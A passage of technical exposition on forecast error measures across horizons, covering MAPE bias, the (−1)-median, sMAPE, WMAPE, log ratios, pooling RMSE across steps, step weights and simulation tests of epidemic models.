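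Four errors from one origin are too few to establish a lasting bias. The textbook chapter *Error measures* describes the tracking signal, which checks for bias by dividing the running sum of the signed errors by the MAE. Values that stay outside the range from −4 to +4 count as evidence of bias. The mechanistic model's tracking signal is 40/10 = 4, the most that four errors can produce, and the learned model's is −0.2. When each step builds on the one before, the errors in one row of the error table also tend to share a sign, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors.

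The MPE can even have the opposite sign to the mean error in the units of the data. The learned model's errors of −10, +12, −12 and +8 average −0.5, so its forecasts are half a unit too low on average. Its MPE is +1.25%, however, because the over-forecast at step 4 counts for more in percentage terms.

Cancellation can also hide bias that differs between groups. *Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a forecasting system for pharmaceutical sales, calls for separate bias figures for each series and horizon because opposite errors in different regions can cancel in the overall mean. Errors can also cancel across steps, so a model that is 10% too high at step 1 and 10% too low at step 2 has an MPE of zero over the two steps.

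### Why over-forecasts weigh more

The percentage error is $\hat{y}/y - 1$. If the quantity is positive, a sensible forecast is never negative, so an under-forecast can be wrong by at most 100%, while an over-forecast can be wrong by any amount. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, list this asymmetry among the disadvantages of the MAPE. A forecast of zero at every step has a MAPE of exactly 100%, so a model with a higher MAPE has done worse than a forecast of zero.

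The MAPE treats over- and underestimates of the same size equally only when the actual value is fixed: if that value is 10, forecasts of 9 and 11 both have an error of 10%. Some papers describe the MAPE as symmetric, including *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (2017), which calls it fair to over- and underestimates. However, a forecast of twice the actual value has an error of 100%, while a forecast of half the actual value has an error of 50%. Forecasters also have to choose a forecast before they know the actual value, and if they forecast 10, the error is 25% if the actual value turns out to be 8 and 17% if it turns out to be 12.

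The difference between doubling and halving matters for multi-step forecasts because a growth rate that is wrong by $\delta$ per step multiplies the forecast by $e^{\delta h}$. Suppose a model forecasts from two origins, with a rate that is 0.1 too high from the first and 0.1 too low from the second:

| Step | Rate 0.1 too high | Rate 0.1 too low | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10.5% | −9.5% | +0.5% |
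| 2 | +22.1% | −18.1% | +2.0% |
| 4 | +49.2% | −33.0% | +8.1% |
| 8 | +122.6% | −55.1% | +33.7% |

The errors in the rate cancel exactly, but the MPE does not. It equals

$$\frac{e^{\delta h} + e^{-\delta h}}{2} - 1 \approx \frac{(\delta h)^2}{2}$$

so at first it quadruples each time the number of steps doubles. The arithmetic is right: the two forecasts really are 8% too high on average at step 4. The mistake would be to conclude that the model overestimates growth. A rising curve of signed percentage errors can come from a model whose growth rate is correct on average.

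### The forecast with the lowest expected MAPE

The asymmetry also affects which forecast a forecaster should give to get the best score. Suppose that the forecaster's uncertainty about a positive quantity has the probability density $f(y)$. The expected absolute percentage error of a forecast $x$, as a fraction, is

$$A(x) = \int_0^x \left(\frac{x}{y} - 1\right) f(y)\,dy + \int_x^\infty \left(1 - \frac{x}{y}\right) f(y)\,dy$$

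where the first integral covers the over-forecasts and the second the under-forecasts. Setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives

$$\int_0^x \frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy = \int_x^\infty \frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy$$

The best forecast is therefore the median of a new distribution whose density is proportional to $f(y)/y$. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls it the (−1)-median, after the exponent in the weight $y^{-1}$. He derives it from a general theorem that multiplying an error measure by a weight that depends only on the actual value has the same effect on the best forecast as multiplying the density by that weight. The MAPE weights the absolute error by $1/y$, which shifts probability toward small outcomes and lowers the median.

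*Error measures* calculates the expected MAPE of several forecasts for the roll of a fair die. A forecast of 3.5, the average roll, has an expected MAPE of 71%, while a forecast of 3 has 61% and a forecast of 2 has 52%. Dividing the probability of each roll by its value gives weights proportional to 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.17, which add up to 2.45. The running total passes half of that at 2, so 2 is the (−1)-median.

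Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, cite a similar example with values spread evenly between 10 and 50. The natural forecast is 30, but 22 has a lower MAPE. The exact optimum from the formula is $\sqrt{10 \times 50} = 22.4$, which has an expected MAPE of 38%, compared with 44% for 30.

For multi-step forecasts, a lognormal distribution is a more realistic case. The logarithm of the quantity is then normal, with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the median of the quantity is $e^m$. In terms of $z = \ln y$, dividing the density by $y$ multiplies it by $e^{-z}$, and completing the square gives

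$$-\frac{(z-m)^2}{2\sigma^2} - z = -\frac{\left(z - (m - \sigma^2)\right)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The new distribution is also lognormal, with $m - \sigma^2$ in place of $m$. The forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is therefore

$$e^{m - \sigma^2} = \text{median} \times e^{-\sigma^2}$$

which for a lognormal is also the mode, or most likely value, as *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020) notes.

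Uncertainty grows with the horizon, so the forecast that minimises the expected absolute percentage error, the (−1)-median, moves further from the median at each step. If the logarithm of the outcome follows a random walk with shocks of standard deviation 0.2, its variance at step $h$ is $\sigma^2 = 0.04h$. The table compares the (−1)-median with the median, which minimises the expected absolute error, and with the mean, which minimises the expected squared error.

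| | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1)-median, relative to the median | −4% | −15% | −33% |
| Mean, relative to the median | +2% | +8% | +22% |
| Expected MAPE of the (−1)-median | 15.9% | 31.1% | 47.3% |
| Expected MAPE of the median | 16.2% | 33.7% | 57.8% |
| Expected MAPE of the mean | 16.6% | 37.1% | 73.2% |

All three forecasts come from the same, correct distribution and contain the same information, but their MAPE curves rise at different rates. A model trained on squared error is fitted to predict the mean, while Rama and colleagues use the median of their simulated epidemics. Comparing two such models by MAPE could show one error growing faster even if both models predicted the system equally well. For a series that returns to a long-run average, the effect levels off along with the uncertainty. If the shocks are the same but the logarithm is mean-reverting with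 $\varphi = 0.8$, the (−1)-median never falls more than about 11% below the median.

Similarly, a forecaster who gives the true mean has no bias in the units of the data but has an expected MPE of $e^{\sigma^2} - 1$, or +17% at step 4. To bring the expected MPE to zero, the forecaster would have to forecast the median multiplied by $e^{-\sigma^2/2}$, which would be too low on average in the units of the data.

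One remedy is to choose the point forecast that minimizes the expected error under the measure being used. *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series* (2018) scores supermarket sales forecasts from 1 to 14 days ahead, using the (−1)-median of each day's predictive distribution for the MAPE and the ordinary median for the mean absolute error. This requires a full predictive distribution at every step. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) notes that few forecasters produce one, so most who use percentage errors apply them to forecasts that are not optimal for them.

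Developers can also train a model to minimise the MAPE directly. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2016) shows that this is equivalent to minimising the absolute error with each case weighted by the inverse of its actual value. Such a model will have a good MAPE and forecasts that are mostly too low. A hospital that planned beds from these forecasts would have too few, though the bias may be harmless on a leaderboard.

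### Actual values at or near zero

One kind of simulated series in *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) represents intermittent demand, in which many periods have no sales. Every series of this kind contained a zero, so the MAPE comparison had to exclude them all.

Small actual values also inflate percentage errors. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested forecasts of bicycle hire in Seoul with a typical error of about 14 bicycles. An error of 14 is 2% of 700 bicycles but 200% of 7, so the hours with little demand dominated the MAPE, even though such an error hardly matters at busy times. In a multi-step forecast of a declining epidemic, the actual values are smallest at the last steps, so the percentage error can keep rising while the error in deaths falls.

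If actual values fall near zero often enough, the MAPE does not converge, however much data is collected. de Myttenaere and colleagues prove that its expected value is finite only if $1/|y|$ has a finite average. A positive quantity fails this condition if the probability of a value below a small threshold $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$, but meets it if that probability shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. When the condition fails, every forecast except zero has an infinite expected MAPE. The lognormal distribution meets the condition because it has so little probability near zero.

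Gneiting simulated an example with infinite expected MAPE, in which three forecasters predicted a volatile asset value one day ahead, 100,000 times. A "statistician" knew how the values arose and forecast their true mean each day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The absolute error divided by the actual value averaged about 258,000 for the statistician, 1.4 million for the optimist and 14,000 for the pessimist. A forecast of almost exactly zero scored 1, or 100%, which was lower than all three.

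Forecasters have several ways of keeping the MAPE when zeros occur:

- **Dropping the zeros.** *Error measures* reports that some software leaves out every period with an actual value of zero. It then makes no difference to the score whether the forecast for such a period was 100 or 1,000.
- **Setting a floor.** *A Predict-then-Correct Loop Based on Few-Shot Continuous Contextual Bandit for Demand Forecasting* (2026) replaces actual values below a small constant with that constant. The score then depends on the constant. A forecast of 5 for an actual value of zero has an error of 500% with a floor of 1 and 50,000% with a floor of 0.01.
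- **Using another formula for zeros.** Yanchenko, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting*, count a forecast $x$ for a zero as an error of $x/(1+x)$, which never exceeds 100%. They note that the best forecast is then at or below the (−1)-median, and often zero when zeros are common.

Percentage errors are also meaningful only on a scale whose zero means "none". A forecast of 12 °C for an actual temperature of 10 °C is 20% too high in Celsius, 7% too high in Fahrenheit and 0.7% too high in kelvins. This is one reason weather forecasters rarely use the MAPE. In Gneiting's survey of the journal *Monthly Weather Review* for 2008, 58 of 63 forecasting papers used squared errors and 2 used absolute percentage errors.

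### What the alternatives repair

The main alternatives to the MAPE give these results for the four-step example:

| | Mechanistic model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| WMAPE | 11.8% | 12.4% |
| Symmetric MAPE | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| Mean absolute log ratio | 0.153 | 0.136 |

Rama and colleagues chose the WMAPE over the MAPE because it can handle zeros. The WMAPE is the only measure in the table that favours the mechanistic model. The learned model's advantage on the MAPE comes mostly from step 4, where the actual value is lowest. Davydenko and Fildes warn about such cases, in which one model's advantage depends on the level of the series.

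If the errors in the WMAPE's numerator keep their signs, the result measures bias and always has the same sign as the mean error. This signed version is +11.8% for the mechanistic model and −0.6% for the learned one.

For a given set of actual values, the WMAPE is the MAE divided by a constant, so the best forecast is the ordinary median rather than the lower (−1)-median. But the median can also be a poor forecast. *Error measures* gives examples of random sales counts with averages of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 per period, all with a median of zero, so a forecast of no sales would have the best expected WMAPE for each. The WMAPE also depends on how one groups the data, as *Phorecaster365* points out. If one series has a total error of 10 on a volume of 100 and another has 10 on a volume of 20, the average of their WMAPEs is 30%, while the WMAPE of the pooled data is 17%.

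The symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE, divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum \frac{|\hat{y}_i - y_i|}{(\hat{y}_i + y_i)/2}$$

*Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes the sMAPE as treating positive and negative errors equally. It does so when errors are compared as ratios, since forecasts of twice and half the actual value both score 67%. But if two forecasts miss by the same amount, the one that is too low gets the larger percentage error. For an actual value of 10, a forecast of 9 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 11 scores 9.5%. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore warn that the sMAPE may favour a model that forecasts slightly too high.

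The sMAPE reduces the MAPE's bias toward low forecasts, although Davydenko and Fildes conclude that it solves none of the MAPE's problems. For a lognormal prediction, the sMAPE's best forecast is the median at every step, so the drift with horizon disappears. For values spread evenly between 10 and 50, its best forecast is about 30.5, much closer to the median of 30 than the MAPE's 22.4. The sMAPE handles zeros and large misses much less well. When the actual value is zero, any positive forecast scores 200%. A forecast 10 times too high scores 164%, and one 100 times too high scores only 196%.

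Dividing by the forecast instead of the actual value reverses the MAPE's bias. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* shows this with methods for combining analysts' stock price forecasts. Methods that gave lower values generally scored better on percentage errors, while those that gave higher values ranked better on errors relative to the forecast. In Gneiting's simulation, the optimist scored better than the statistician when errors were divided by the forecast.

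The log ratio, $\ln(\hat{y}/y)$, treats a doubling and a halving as errors of equal size and opposite sign. *A Better Measure of Relative Prediction Accuracy for Model Selection* (2015) proposes it as a way to avoid the MAPE's preference for low forecasts. For errors in a growth rate it is especially convenient, since

$$\ln e^{\delta h} = \delta h$$

If the error in the rate is a constant $\delta$, the log ratio of forecast to actual value plotted against the step is a straight line with slope $\delta$. Rates that are wrong by +0.1 and −0.1 therefore give log ratios of +0.4 and −0.4 at step 4, which average to zero. For any positive distribution, forecasting the median gives the lowest mean absolute log ratio.

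The log ratio is still undefined when either the forecast or the actual value is zero, and values close to zero still produce large errors. Most readers will also need it converted to a percentage. A mean log ratio of 0.153, for example, means that forecasts are typically $e^{0.153} = 1.17$ times the actual values, or 17% too high. Forecasts chosen to match the median of a right-skewed quantity are too low on average, so adding them up tends to underestimate the total.

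### When the MAPE is a reasonable choice

The MAPE has no units, so people can use it to compare forecasts for a city with forecasts for a country, and almost everyone understands "wrong by 8% on average". In three business surveys from 1995 to 2007 listed by Gneiting, between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage errors, while at most 10% used squared errors. De Myttenaere and colleagues write that relative errors are natural in finance, where people often measure gains and losses that way, and that forecasters often use the MAPE for quantities that stay well above zero, such as electricity consumption.

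The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) can also be more dependable than the root mean squared error (RMSE) for comparing methods across many series. Armstrong and Collopy ranked 11 forecasting methods on five separate samples of 18 yearly series, did the same with 13 methods on quarterly series, and checked how well the rankings from different samples agreed. The average rank correlation was 0.50 for the MAPE and 0.20 for the RMSE, because a few series with large numbers can dominate an RMSE. They also point out that percentage errors have no obvious meaning for many decisions, since the cost of excess stock depends on the number of items and not on the percentage error.

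Most of the MAPE's distortions are small when relative uncertainty is small. If the logarithm of a quantity has a standard deviation of 0.05, the (−1)-median is only 0.25% below the median, and forecasting the median gives an expected MPE of about +0.1%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, these figures rise to 22% and +13%. Uncertainty can grow this much within a single series as the horizon lengthens, so a MAPE that works well at step 1 may be misleading by the last step.

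## How per-step errors become one score

Forecasters often combine the errors from many origins and several steps into a horizon score, a single number for all steps up to $H$, because the full table has more numbers than most readers want. For example, SAP's *Horizon-Wide MAPE*, an indicator in its business software, is the plain average of the MAPEs at each step. SAP explains that a value of 12% means an error of about 12% for anyone who uses one of the forecasts. That is a fair reading if the error curve is flat, but the mechanistic model in the four-step example has an average of 18% and errors that range from 2% to 50%.

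The MAE and the MAPE are plain averages, so if every step has the same number of forecasts, averaging each column of the table and then averaging those results gives the same value as averaging all the cells at once. The RMSE also includes a square root, so its value depends on whether the root is taken before or after averaging over steps.

### Taking the root before or after averaging

Let $r_h$ be the RMSE at step $h$. The mean of per-step RMSEs, $\bar r$, takes the root at each step and then averages. The pooled RMSE, $R$, averages the squares and then takes one root:

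$$\bar r = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h, \qquad R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h^2}$$

To compare them, write each RMSE as the mean plus a deviation, $r_h = \bar r + d_h$. Then

$$R^2 = \frac{1}{H}\sum (\bar r + d_h)^2 = \bar r^2 + \frac{2\bar r}{H}\sum d_h + \frac{1}{H}\sum d_h^2 = \bar r^2 + \text{Var}(r_h)$$

The middle term disappears because the deviations sum to zero. The squared pooled RMSE therefore equals the squared mean of the per-step RMSEs plus their variance across steps. The two scores are equal only when the error curve is flat, and the steeper the curve, the further the pooled RMSE is above the mean.

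Suppose that the absolute errors in the four-step example were RMSEs over many origins:

| | Mechanistic model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE at steps 1 to 4 | 2, 6, 12, 20 | 10, 12, 12, 8 |
| Mean of per-step RMSEs | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| Variance across steps | 46 | 2.75 |
| Pooled RMSE | $\sqrt{100 + 46} = 12.1$ | $\sqrt{110.25 + 2.75} = 10.6$ |

The mechanistic model has a lower mean per-step RMSE than the learned model but a higher pooled RMSE. Step 4 accounts for 400 of the mechanistic model's 584 units of squared error, or 68%, but only 14% of the learned model's. Reducing the mechanistic model's RMSE from 20 to 19 at step 4 would remove 39 units, while reducing it from 2 to 1 at step 1 would remove 3. Either change would lower the mean per-step RMSE by the same amount.

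A model with the lower RMSE at every step also has the better score under both calculations, so the order of the calculation can reverse a ranking only if the two error curves cross. In the example, the mechanistic model has the lower RMSE at steps 1 and 2, the models tie at step 3, and the learned model has the lower RMSE at step 4.

*Guidelines for computing aggregate statistics*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, recommends averaging daily RMSEs by squaring them, averaging the squares and then taking the root. The World Meteorological Organization's forecasting manual (WMO, 2023) likewise prescribes averaging the mean squared error. Both rules are for averages over dates, but the same arithmetic applies to steps.

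Another advantage of pooling is that the result does not depend on how the steps are grouped. Pooling the mechanistic model's steps in pairs gives an RMSE of 4.5 for steps 1 and 2 and 16.5 for steps 3 and 4. The mean of these is 10.5, compared with 10.0 for single steps, while the pooled RMSE is 12.1 either way. A forecaster who switched from daily to weekly steps could therefore change the mean of per-step RMSEs without changing any forecast. At the other extreme from pooling, taking the root of each squared error before averaging gives the MAE, so the mean of per-step RMSEs always lies between the MAE and the pooled RMSE.

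### How large the difference is

Let $c$ be the standard deviation of the per-step RMSEs divided by their mean. The variance identity then gives

$$\frac{R}{\bar r} = \sqrt{1 + c^2} \approx 1 + \frac{c^2}{2}$$

The pooled RMSE is 2% higher than the mean when $c = 0.2$ and 12% higher when $c = 0.5$. In the example, it is 21% higher for the mechanistic model ($c = 0.68$) and 1% higher for the learned one ($c = 0.16$).

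The three basic curves from the mathematics of error growth, with the same constants as before, give these results over ten steps:

| | Mean of per-step RMSEs | Pooled RMSE | Difference | Share of squared error from step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-reverting series | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1% | 12% |
| Random walk | 2.25 | 2.35 | 4% | 18% |
| Chaotic system | 0.21 | 0.29 | 36% | 44% |

The choice hardly matters for the mean-reverting series, because its error soon levels off. The chaotic system's error is still rising steeply at step 10, so that step alone accounts for almost half of the pooled score.

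*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for global weather models, compares taking the square root before and after averaging over dates, using real forecasts. The first version of the benchmark calculated an RMSE over the globe for each date, then averaged these values over dates. The second version averages the squared errors over both the globe and dates before taking the root, which is how ECMWF and the WMO define the RMSE. The results differed by less than 2% on average.

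The difference is small because the RMSE varies little between dates, since each date's value is already an average over the whole globe. By the identity, a 2% difference corresponds to a standard deviation across dates of about a fifth of the mean. But Rasp and colleagues averaged over dates at a fixed lead time, and errors vary far more between lead times. In Bach and colleagues' example values for the 500-hectopascal height, the RMSE rises from 13 metres on day 1 to 89 metres on day 10. The mean of the ten daily values is 53 metres and the pooled RMSE is 60 metres, a difference of 12%.

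### Averaging ratios

Division causes the same problem as the root. CAWCR illustrates it with the frequency bias of a rain forecast, which is the forecast rain area divided by the observed one. Suppose a forecast shows rain over 20% of a region on each of 30 days. It is exactly right on 29 days, but on the other day rain falls on only 2% of the region, so the ratio for that day is 10. The average of the daily ratios is 1.30, which suggests a serious bias, but the total forecast area divided by the total observed area is 1.03.

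In the four-step example, the learned model has the lower MAPE and the mechanistic model has the lower WMAPE, because the MAPE is a mean of ratios and the WMAPE is a ratio of totals.

Baseline-normalised errors can be averaged in three ways. If $E_h$ is the model's error at step $h$ and $B_h$ is the baseline's, these are

$$\text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{H}\sum\frac{E_h}{B_h}, \qquad \text{ratio of means} = \frac{\sum E_h}{\sum B_h}, \qquad \text{geometric mean} = \left(\prod\frac{E_h}{B_h}\right)^{1/H}$$

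In the example, the persistence forecast misses by 5, 25, 15 and 55, which gives:

| | Ratio at steps 1 to 4 | Mean of ratios | Ratio of means | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic model | 0.40, 0.24, 0.80, 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Learned model | 2.00, 0.48, 0.80, 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The models are almost equal on the ratio of means, but the mean of ratios makes the learned model look nearly twice as bad. Most of that difference comes from step 1, where the learned model misses by 10 and persistence happens to miss by only 5. The ratio of means weights each step in proportion to the baseline's error, so step 4 gets 55% of the weight and step 1 gets 5%. Both scores depend on the baseline. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that a baseline's own errors can push such scores up or down, so it matters how well the baseline forecasts at the horizon in question. Persistence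 usually gets worse at longer horizons, so a normalised error can fall while the model's own error rises.

A more basic fault of the mean of ratios is that it can make each model look worse than the other, depending on which is the baseline. The mechanistic model's errors divided by the learned model's are 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2.5, with a mean of 1.05, so the mechanistic model looks 5% worse. The inverse ratios are 5, 2, 1 and 0.4, with a mean of 2.1, so the learned model looks more than twice as bad. Davydenko and Fildes trace this to the way ratios average: halving the error at one place and doubling it at another gives ratios of ½ and 2, whose mean is 1.25, so the baseline appears better than it is. The geometric mean of ½ and 2 is 1. For the two models, the geometric mean is 0.71 with the learned model as the baseline and 1.41 with the mechanistic model as the baseline. The two results agree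 because 1.41 is 1/0.71.

*fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark of forecasting tasks, uses the geometric mean so that its final ranking does not depend on the baseline. It also limits every ratio to between 0.01 and 100, because otherwise a single tiny error can dominate the mean. If the mechanistic model had missed by 0.02 instead of 2 at step 1, its geometric mean would have fallen from 0.41 to 0.13, although the forecast would have been hardly more useful. With the limit, it would have fallen to 0.16. An error of exactly zero would also give 0.16 with the limit, but a perfect score without it.

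For forecasts across many series, Davydenko and Fildes recommend a geometric mean in which each series counts in proportion to its number of forecasts. The same formula works across steps. With $n_h$ forecasts at step $h$, and with $E_h$ and $B_h$ as MAEs, it is

$$\exp\left(\frac{\sum n_h \ln(E_h/B_h)}{\sum n_h}\right)$$

Each MAE should come from more than about five forecasts. With only one forecast in each ratio, the geometric mean can favour a model that is usually very close and occasionally far off. Davydenko and Fildes give an example in which two methods have the same expected squared error, but one has more very small and very large errors. The geometric mean of its individual ratios is 0.69, so it appears 31% better.

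The ratio of means is easiest to justify when all errors share a unit and an error of 10 is equally bad at every step. When the errors come from variables with different units, such as pressure and wind speed, adding them makes no sense, and the geometric mean is safer.

### Step weights

A plain average gives every step the same weight, but other weights can change which model scores better. At the four steps of the example, the mechanistic model's RMSE minus the learned model's is −8, −6, 0 and +12. If the first three steps share the remaining weight equally, the learned model has the lower mean of per-step RMSEs once step 4 has more than 28% of the weight. The threshold is 17% for the pooled RMSE and 13% for the MAPE. The three scores disagree under equal weighting because step 4 then has 25% of the weight, which is enough for the learned model to have the lower pooled RMSE and MAPE but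 not the lower mean of per-step RMSEs.

Some weather services publish their weights. The *Global NWP Index documentation* (2010) describes how the Met Office, the UK's weather service, combined scores for pressure, height and wind, one to five days ahead, into a single index. For sea-level pressure in the northern hemisphere, the weights for days 1 to 5 were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 4. All the weights in the index add up to 100, with 53 for day 1 and 6 each for days 4 and 5. The Met Office says the weights reflect its agreed mission. The *General Operations (GO) Index Description*, from DTC, a US centre that tests weather models, weights forecasts for 12, 24, 36 and 48 hours ahead in the ratio 4:3:2:1.

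Weighting the squared errors in the example by 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives a pooled RMSE of 9.0 for the mechanistic model and 10.9 for the learned one, which reverses the ranking with equal weights.

Both indices apply their weights to skill scores, which equal one minus the squared ratio of the model's RMSE to a baseline's. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the baseline. CAWCR recommends calculating skill from pooled errors instead. In the example, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and persistence as the baseline, the learned model's average skill score is −0.80, even though it beats persistence at the last three steps. Its error at step 1 is twice that of persistence, which makes its skill there −3. Pooling the squared errors with the same weights before calculating skill gives +0.78. An index of pressure and wind cannot pool errors across its variables, but it could pool them over the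 steps for each variable before calculating skill.

Other scores weight steps unequally, though nobody chose the weights. Many papers on long forecasts report the average error over the first 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. Some, including *The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* (2025), then average the four results. Each of the first 96 steps enters all four averages, while a step after 336 enters only the last, where it is one of 720. Each of the first 96 steps therefore counts about 14 times as much as a step after 336. Together, the first 96 steps have 48% of the total weight, and the last 384 have 13%.

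The weights also determine whether a change to a model counts as an improvement. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) trained a statistical model to make accurate forecasts that also stay stable for a given date from one origin to the next. It reports that mean squared error rose by 3.9%, but forecasts from step 3 onward became more accurate, by up to about 6% around steps 9 to 12. A shop that reorders every day might reject the new model, while a factory that plans production ten steps ahead might prefer it.

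### Averages that are not comparable

Later steps can have fewer forecasts than early ones, as in the London epidemic series. Suppose the error table has four origins and the series ends one step after the last origin. Step 1 then has four forecasts, step 2 three, step 3 two and step 4 one. Averaging all the cells gives the steps weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the same weights that reversed the ranking above. Averaging each column first restores equal weights, but the columns still cover different periods. If the last origins fall in a calm period, they lower the error at step 1 but don't affect step 4, so error appears to grow faster with horizon than it does.

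The effect is small when there are many origins. Rasp and colleagues score every forecast that starts at midnight or noon in 2020, including some that run into 2021. Restricting the scores to times within 2020 made a negligible difference.

Percentage errors are undefined when the actual value is zero, and dropping them changes the weights in a similar way. If the actual value at step 4 of the example had been zero, software that drops such cells would have reported a MAPE of 7.3% for the mechanistic model and 11.7% for the learned one. The mechanistic model would have won because its worst forecast was dropped. In a fading epidemic the zeros come mostly at the late steps, so dropping them makes a long forecast look better. A zero actual value removes the same cell for every model, but the log ratio is also undefined when a forecast is zero, so it can remove different cells for different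 models.

Averages up to different horizons are not comparable either. In the example, the mechanistic model has a MAPE of 3.5% over the first two steps and the learned model has 10%, but over all four steps the learned model has the lower MAPE. *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (2025) lists results for one series of electricity transformer data in which Autoformer has the lowest mean squared error over 96 steps, FiLM over 192 and 720, and N-HiTS over 336. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) warns that doing well on such fixed horizons could become the goal of the research instead of a way to judge forecasts.

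An average up to $H$ also rises more slowly than the error itself, because it still includes the easy early steps. If the same model and origins lie behind two averages $A_1$ and $A_2$ of a measure such as the MAE, up to horizons $H_1$ and $H_2$, the average over only the later steps is

$$\frac{H_2A_2 - H_1A_1}{H_2 - H_1}$$

The mechanistic model's error averages 3.5% over the first two steps and 18% over the first four, so it averages 32.5% over steps 3 and 4. For RMSEs, the formula applies to the squared values.

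A related mistake is to compare one model's average error over the whole path with another's error at the endpoint. In the example, the learned model has the lower error on both measures, but its endpoint error of 20% is higher than the mechanistic model's path average of 18%, so comparing those two figures would wrongly favor the mechanistic model. *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) tests models separately on the whole price path and on the final price. A company that rents out phones and will sell them after a year may care mostly about the final price.

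Buczyński and colleagues calculate each measure for every product, average over products, and then average over test periods. For the MAPE, the order of averaging makes no difference if every product has the same number of days. For the RMSE, which they also list, this method averages square roots, so the result generally differs from the RMSE of all the errors pooled together. Their year-long tests use only three origins, 30 days apart, so each path shares 335 of its 365 days with the next. More than a thousand daily errors per product may therefore reflect little more than one year of market history.

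Another problem with averaging signed errors is that opposite biases at different steps cancel. Rasp and colleagues avoid a similar cancellation between locations by squaring the bias at each one, averaging over the globe and taking the square root. For a model with average errors of −10, −4, +4 and +10 at four steps, the same calculation across steps gives a bias of 7.6, while the plain mean is zero. Cancellation is harmless only if the user needs the total over all steps. In the earlier four-step example, the actual values add up to 340, the mechanistic forecasts to 380 and the learned forecasts to 338, so the learned model is much better for ordering a single delivery to cover the whole period.

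### A procedure for a horizon score

Reporting the error at each step avoids most of these problems. In *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024) write that learned weather models are usually given one score for each lead time, variable and height in the atmosphere. They warn that even these scores can hide rare but systematic errors. Summarizing the errors across steps loses more detail. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a study of air pollution in Elche, Spain, found models that had similar predictability horizons (a single number for how far ahead a model is useful) but differed substantially in their advantage over persistence at intermediate steps.

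When a decision does require one number, forecasters can calculate it as follows:

1. Set the step weights $w_h$, which add up to 1, according to the use of the forecast, and publish them before scoring any model. A hospital that needs two weeks to hire staff has little use for accuracy in week 1 and might give most of the weight to weeks 2 to 4.
2. Score every model on the same origins and the same cells. If one model lacks a forecast, leave that cell out for all of them and report how many cells are missing at each step. The WMO manual follows this principle for weather stations, comparing models only on the stations that all centres use.
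3. Plot the error curve for each model and for the baseline, along with the signed error at each step. If one model has the lowest error at every step, it wins under any set of weights. If the curves cross, report where.
4. Average the squared errors within each step, apply the weights and take the root last. With $n$ origins and $e_{i,h}$ as the error from origin $i$ at step $h$,

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_{i,h}^2\right)}$$

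5. To normalise the score, calculate it for the baseline in the same way and divide once, at the end. Use a geometric mean to combine the resulting ratios across variables or series with different units.
6. Repeat the calculation with a shorter horizon and with other weights that a user might reasonably choose. If the ranking changes, publish that result beside the main score, together with a significance test of the difference.

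## Simulations where the truth is known

In a simulation, researchers write the rule that produces the data, so they can check a forecast against the exact path of the system and an estimated parameter against its true value. They can also create hundreds of epidemics or change only the amount of noise, which nobody can do with real epidemics.

The main weakness of simulated tests is that the choice of rule used to generate the data can decide the result. A mechanistic model has no structural error when the data come from its own equations, while a learned model still has to approximate them. Such a test shows how well a mechanistic model can forecast when its equations are right, but real systems rarely match a model's equations this closely.

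### Two models with the right equations

Rama and colleagues generated their two simulated epidemics from the equations that both their models use. The slower epidemic had a basic reproduction number of 1.5 and lasted 34 weeks, and the faster one had a reproduction number of 2.0 and lasted 24 weeks. To imitate real surveillance, the team added random noise to each week's count of new infections, with a standard deviation of about 10% when counts were large. The team gave both models the correct stage lengths and contact rates between age groups, but the models had to estimate the reproduction number and how far the epidemic had progressed when the data began.

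The team trained the physics-informed neural network once, on solutions of the epidemic equations for 1,089 combinations of parameters rather than on the epidemics themselves. They then searched for the parameters that best matched the weekly counts. The experiment therefore compares two ways of solving and fitting the same equations, and does not include a model that learned its rule from epidemic data alone.

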